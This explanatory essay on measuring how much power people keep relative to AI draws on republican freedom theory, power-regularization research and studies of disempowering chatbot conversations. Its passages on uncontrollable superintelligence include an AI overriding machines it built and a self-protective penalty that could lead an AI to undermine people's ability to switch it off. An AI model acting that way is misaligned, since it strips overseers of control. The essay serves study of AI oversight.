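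The ratings are approximate too. More than 95 per cent of the AI rater's scores were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every score except "severe". The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem. Sharma and colleagues studied one company's chatbot and saw only single conversations, so they could not see how a person changed over months.

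In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this was because the models, the users or the users' trust in AI had changed. Users in this set gave such conversations more thumbs-up than usual. In a further test with artificial prompts, a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. Training a chatbot on users' ratings like these would be close to using Carroll and colleagues' final reward, because people the AI had already influenced would be judging its influence.

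## Power an AI holds but does not use

The persuader has to act on a person to affect what they choose, but the guardian might never do anything except what the person asks. As long as it complies, the person has a POWER of 4/5 and 2 bits of empowerment, the same as with the toolmaker's machine. If it refused, only outcome 1 would be left, and the person would have a POWER of 1/2 and 0 bits of empowerment, less than the 2/3 and 1 bit they had alone. Whether the person has already lost something while the guardian still complies is a version of an old question about freedom.

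### The kindly master

Pettit's best-known example is a slave whose master is gentle and never interferes. The slave does as they like, but only because the master lets them. In an interview published by Persuasion, Pettit says the view that such a slave is unfree dates back to ancient Rome, where simply having a master, or *dominus*, made someone unfree.

Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is able to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects don't control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains two ways this differs from defining freedom as non-interference. A slave is unfree even if nobody interferes with them. Citizens can also be free while the state taxes them, provided that institutions force the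 state to follow interests the citizens themselves avow.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the older definition of freedom as the absence of constraints imposed by other people already explains what is wrong with the slave's position. *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) sets out two parts of this reply.

Freedom depends on which actions a person can combine. A slave who has to flatter the master can go to market or speak their mind, but can't do both. Suppose a person chooses whether to criticise the guardian and which of four outcomes to request. If the guardian ignored criticism, they would have eight possible combinations, or 3 bits of empowerment. If it refuses critics' requests and gives them only outcome 1, they have five combinations, or about 2.3 bits. Ordinary measures can therefore detect conditions on an AI's help, as long as the model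 includes those conditions.

The second part is that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere if the person tries something. A kind master may change their mood, or die and leave the slave to someone worse. If the guardian refuses requests at random with probability p, the person's POWER is

(1 − p) × 4/5 + p × 1/2 = 0.8 − 0.3p.

If the guardian refuses 1 per cent of the time, this is 0.797, almost as good as with the toolmaker's machine. The person does better with the guardian than alone unless the guardian refuses more than four times in nine.

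Pettit answers that what matters is whether others are able to interfere, however unlikely they are to do it. Suppose a kind husband would almost certainly never restrict his wife, but the norms of their society permit him to. She is subject to his power whether he likes it or not, and other people, such as employers, may treat her accordingly. Carter and Kramer's side replies that it is highly unrealistic to suppose someone with so much power would be so unlikely to use it. They add that if such a person did exist, anyone under that person's power would have no reason to live in fear, and we would have no reason to call them unfree.

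This reply is weaker for AI than for husbands and masters. We know roughly how people behave when they have unchecked power over others, and it isn't reassuring. But AI designers are trying to achieve the case that seemed unrealistic, in which great ability comes with a tiny chance of misuse. We don't yet have a comparable record for AI from which to estimate that chance, so we might have to choose a value for p with little evidence.

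### Other people's goodwill

Pettit's position has the awkward consequence that nobody is ever free to do anything. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then any stranger who could stab us in the street makes us unfree, and so does any waiter who could poison our lunch.

Pettit and others have replied that the stranger can't stab anyone with impunity, because the law would punish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how reliable the punishment has to be. Prosecuting 70 per cent of stabbings may be enough, but even if every stabbing led to prosecution, there would still be victims, and it would be strange to say that being stabbed took away none of their freedom. Carter and Shnayderman, following Kramer, add that somebody could always take over the state and then act with impunity towards everyone. Kramer argues that such a danger is always a matter of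 probability.

Groups cause a similar problem, because enough people acting together could overpower anyone. Defenders of Pettit's view reply that a group dominates only if it is a capable team, meaning that its members know each other's intentions and have an obvious plan. Two strangers who would both like to rob a passer-by are not yet a team. But this makes domination depend on how easily agents can coordinate. A million copies of one AI model might count as a capable team from the start, even if each copy could do little alone.

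Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have more recently proposed that we can ignore a possible kind of interference if nobody would act differently on learning for certain that it won't happen. In a society where wives are expected to obey, the news that one husband is harmless would matter because people might start offering his wife work, whereas in San Francisco it would change nothing. Critics object that this is just another way of saying that the interference is improbable. They also describe a husband who can lock his wife in the house when everyone knows that she is terminally ill and deeply depressed and has no wish to go out. He still has the power to lock the door, even though nobody would act differently on learning that he never will.

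The same test gives mixed results for AI. If people keep paper records and spare generators in case an AI system stops cooperating, a guarantee of its cooperation would change what they do, so their caution shows that they are exposed. But people who have given up all their backups have no precautions left to drop, so the test could find nothing wrong in the society that depends on the AI most.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that the two sides disagree about what freedom means, not about whether republican policies are acceptable. Kramer argues that the best way to make oppression less likely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. If this also holds for AI, people who care only about probabilities have a reason to object to the guardian's position before the guardian refuses anything.

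### A friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to a benevolent AI far more intelligent than people. He argues that such an AI would dominate us even if it never interfered in our choices, because it could interfere at will and we couldn't control whether it did. He compares our position to that of pets. Luck (2024) sets out Sparrow's argument and replies to it in *Freedom, AI and God*.

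Sparrow argues that an AI would not solve the problem by asking people what they want and then doing it, as a good government does. Citizens can remove a government that stops listening, but nobody could remove a superintelligence. Building an AI that is unable to act against people's interests might solve the problem, but Sparrow doubts that designers could do this.

Luck accepts that the AI would dominate us, but not that this would necessarily be bad. If it were, Luck argues, we should also hope that there is no God, since even a perfectly good God would have power over us that we couldn't check. Luck then imagines that humanity becomes corrupt and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that could never act against our interests would let this happen, while an AI that could act against them would stop it. Luck prefers the AI that would stop us,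 and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

Parental power is acceptable partly because children grow up and courts can take them away from abusive parents. The comparison with parents leaves this out. Luck's argument also assumes an AI that interferes only when it should, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like that. The disagreement between Sparrow and Luck matters less for measurement, because both think that people lose freedom under such an AI. A measure that showed no loss would be wrong on either view.

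### What a person can count on

Guaranteed power is what a person can bring about whatever the AI does. To calculate it, we take each goal the person might have, assume that the AI does whatever is worst for that goal, and find the best result the person can still get. Averaging over goals gives

guaranteed POWER = E[max min V(π, μ)],

where π is the person's policy, μ is the AI's policy, V is the reward the person then expects, the maximum is over π and the minimum is over μ. In the test cases, rewards are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

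| Case | POWER given what the AI does now | Guaranteed POWER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Toolmaker | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Rival | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gatekeeper that ignores the person's wishes | 2/3 | 2/5 | 4/15 |
| Persuader | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Guardian that complies | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 |

The guarantee separates the guardian from the toolmaker, which no measure based on the AI's present behaviour could do. It doesn't help with the persuader, because POWER still doesn't account for where a person's goal came from. On its own, it also gives the guardian and the rival the same score, although the guardian delivers everything the person asks for and the rival has taken something away. We therefore need both columns, because the first shows what the person gets and the gap between the two shows how much of it depends on the AI's continued cooperation.

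Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, describes guarantees without using rewards by means of an effectivity function. This function lists, for each person or group, the sets of outcomes they can keep the result within, whatever everyone else does. With the toolmaker's machine, the person can force any single outcome. With the guardian, they can force only outcome 1. With the gatekeeper, they can't force any single outcome, but they can rule out any one of the four by picking the other member of the pair.

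The guardian can't force outcome 2, 3 or 4 either, because it delivers only what the person requests. But it can veto every outcome except the default. A safety check that covered only the outcomes the AI could impose would therefore miss most of its power.

Guaranteed power becomes a less useful measure as the AI becomes more capable. By Wang's theorem, if an AI can force every outcome, nobody else can guarantee anything. If the guardian could impose any outcome, the person's guaranteed POWER would be 1/5, the average reward of the worst of four outcomes, whether the AI had always obeyed the person's requests or always ignored them. The toolmaker's good score also depends on the assumption that the AI can't override its machine. A capable enough AI could presumably break or reprogram any machine it had built, and would then be another guardian.

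Other people could stab us, so if we assume the worst of everyone, nobody has much guaranteed power, with or without AI. For the measure to be informative, we have to limit what we assume the other party might do, or give the worst case less than full weight.

### Putting a price on exposure

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, do both. They study teams of AI agents and define one agent's power over another by a deviation that lasts a single step:

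power of j over i = (i's expected reward if everyone behaves as usual) − (i's expected reward if j takes the action that is worst for i now, and then behaves as usual).

The toolmaker has no power over the person by this definition, and the guardian has 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10, the same as the gap in the table.

Each agent then tries to maximise its reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much that power matters. In one of Li and Dennis's examples, a player can choose X, which earns 3 but lets an opponent reduce this to 0, or Y, which earns 2 whatever the opponent does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player should choose Y if λ is more than 1/3.

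It isn't obvious that a group of such agents could ever settle down. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game, but it assumes that rewards depend on what players do. Here they also depend on what players could have done. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium always exists by turning the penalty into a risk:

1. They build a second game in which an adversary sometimes takes control of one of an agent's teammates for one step and does whatever is worst for that agent.
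2. They show that a policy is worth as much in this game as in the original game with the penalty.
3. The second game has ordinary rewards, so it has an equilibrium, and the same policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

The guardian's case shows why the penalty and the risk are equivalent. Subtracting λ times the guardian's power from the person's POWER gives 0.8 − 0.3λ, which is the earlier formula for a guardian that refuses with probability p, with λ in place of p.

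Pettit and his critics could therefore use the same measure with different values of λ. Carter and Kramer would set λ to the probability that the AI will refuse. Someone who agrees with Pettit objects to the AI's ability to refuse even if it never will, so they could set λ higher, up to λ = 1, where only the guarantee counts.

Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after an agent has misbehaved. If they applied it only at the start, the agents would stop protecting themselves against further failures once a teammate had failed.

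Researchers have tested two training methods. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) occasionally replaces a teammate's action during training with a harmful one, so the agent learns to limit the damage. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates at every step how much harm the teammate could do and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward.

The main tests used a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot further away. They can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they can make only eight. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. The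 table gives averages, mostly over five training runs, with power added up over each game.

| Version and training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
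| Explosive, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, both methods lost about a tenth of the reward and more than halved the cooks' average exposure. In the explosive kitchen, Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001, so SBPR produced harmful actions too rarely for the cooks to learn much from them. PRIM, which considers the worst action at every step, almost eliminated the danger with the same loss of reward.

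These results show that agents can learn to give up a modest amount of reward for independence when it is available. *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the method to harmful messages, so that agents rely less on what their teammates tell them. The paper notes that the penalty can change behaviour only if the environment offers more than one acceptable solution. For example, a cook without a private pot has to trust the other cook, whatever the value of λ.

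Li and Dennis's definition of power would cause two problems if we used it to protect people from AI. It measures how much worse an agent could behave than it does now, so a tyrant who already treats someone as badly as possible counts as having no power over them. It also considers only one-step deviations, so a guardian that could refuse once counts as having as much power as one that could refuse forever. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

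The most serious problem is that the penalty teaches each agent to reduce the power that others have over it. An AI trained this way alongside people would have a reason to reduce their power over it, which might include their ability to switch it off. To protect people, designers would instead have to penalise the AI for its own power over them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest doing something similar within their measure of human power, by having designers force the AI to plan as though, at some small rate, it will turn into an agent that acts at random or even tries to minimise people's power. Suppose the guardian assumes a 1 per cent chance at each step that it will start refusing every request and never stop. After 59 steps, the chance that it has turned is above four in nine, and the person can expect less POWER than they would have had alone. An AI that planned this way would have a reason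 to build the person a machine instead of making itself indispensable. It might also value a working destroy button more, since the button would be useful if the AI turned hostile.

The effect depends on how far ahead the AI looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, an outcome 59 steps away has a weight of only 0.002, so the AI would almost ignore it. If the AI became capable enough to break the machine, the machine would protect the person only against random behaviour, or against hostility that people could stop in time. The AI would then have to limit its own future abilities, and it would do so only if its model of the world included those abilities.

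### Consent, accountability and a way out

Pettit objects only to power that the people under it don't control. We accept that doctors, courts and employers have much power over us, partly because we agreed to it, can challenge it, or can leave. A formal model can represent some of these conditions more easily than others.

Leaving is the easiest to model, because it is an action with consequences. If the person can stop using the guardian and return to their own two methods, their guaranteed POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the gap shrinks from 3/10 to 2/15. The model has to include whether the person still remembers how to use those methods, because a right to leave helps little if they can no longer manage alone.

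We can also model an appeal by supposing that a reviewer overturns the guardian's refusals with probability q. The person's guaranteed POWER is then 1/2 + 0.3q, which exceeds what they had alone if q is above 5/9. But the person now depends on the reviewer as well. If the guardian can ignore the reviewer, as Sparrow expects of a superintelligence, q is 0 even if the person has a legal right to appeal.

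Accountability is harder to combine with guaranteed power. A fine or the threat of retraining gives the AI, or the company that runs it, a reason to comply, but it doesn't make refusal impossible. Guaranteed power is calculated by assuming the AI does the worst it can, whatever the penalty, so adding a fine doesn't change the result. One could count only what the AI can do without being punished, which is close to Pettit's condition about impunity. This raises the earlier question of how reliable the punishment has to be, and the question of whether a particular AI responds to punishment at all.

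A binding commitment avoids this difficulty because the AI can no longer refuse. If the guardian could bind itself to comply, the person's guaranteed POWER would be 4/5. Heitzig and Potham assume that such commitments bind, and their AI would generally make them. In practice, something other than the AI's goodwill would have to enforce them.

A formal model can include the moment when a person accepts the guardian's terms, but this does not change what the guardian can do afterwards. Consent is also easier to record than to interpret, because two people could click the same button, one after careful thought and the other because every employer in town required it. Knowing what options they had when they agreed helps us distinguish these cases, and knowing what they understood helps more, if we can find out.

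Some of what makes power legitimate doesn't appear in states, actions and probabilities. One guardian might refuse to deliver outcome 2 because it is a poison meant for a neighbour, and another because it is a newspaper critical of the AI. If the model treats both as "outcome 2", it represents the two guardians identically. Designers could add labels for harm and free speech, but they would first have to decide which refusals are justified. Similarly, the fact that a reviewer overturns nine refusals in ten doesn't show whether the reviewer is fair.

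### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. This need gives people some control over these institutions that doesn't depend on formal rights. If AI takes over these roles, people lose that control, even if no institution becomes hostile and no AI disobeys anyone.

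Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes on people's work and could gain 30 by seizing their farmland. If people responded by refusing to work for half the year, the government would lose 50 in taxes, more than it would gain from the land. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and taxes on people bring in only 20 a year. The same strike would cost the government 10, so it would profit from the seizure.

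Meanwhile, AI systems might expand everyone's personal options by giving each citizen better medical advice, cheaper goods and free tuition, so POWER and empowerment would rise for the whole population. Both measures take the government's present conduct as given, so they don't register a seizure that hasn't happened yet. Measuring each individual's guaranteed power doesn't reveal the change either, because no citizen could ever have stopped a seizure alone.

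Effectivity functions cover groups as well as individuals, but this does not solve the problem. Even if all the citizens strike together, the government could still go ahead with the seizure, though it would lose more by doing so. As with the fine, a worst-case measure leaves out influence that works through the other side's interests. To include it, a modeller has to specify what the government wants and calculate how it would respond to a strike.

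One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions already look after many people they don't need. Pensioners and severely disabled people have legal rights in many countries, and pensioners have votes. This is some evidence that laws and moral concern can protect people without economic leverage. However, these protections grew up in societies that depended on the work of most of their citizens, who expected to grow old and could defend the rules. We don't know how well they would last if almost nobody's work mattered. Countries that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison. Some of their governments are barely accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

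People could also gain new kinds of leverage. If citizens owned the AI systems, or the land and power stations those systems use, the government would need their property instead of their labour. AI might also help people notice abuses and organise against them. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, and the government could also use AI to organise.

We could estimate in advance how much an institution would lose if people stopped cooperating with it. In the example, this potential loss falls from 50 to 10 before the government has done anything to anyone.
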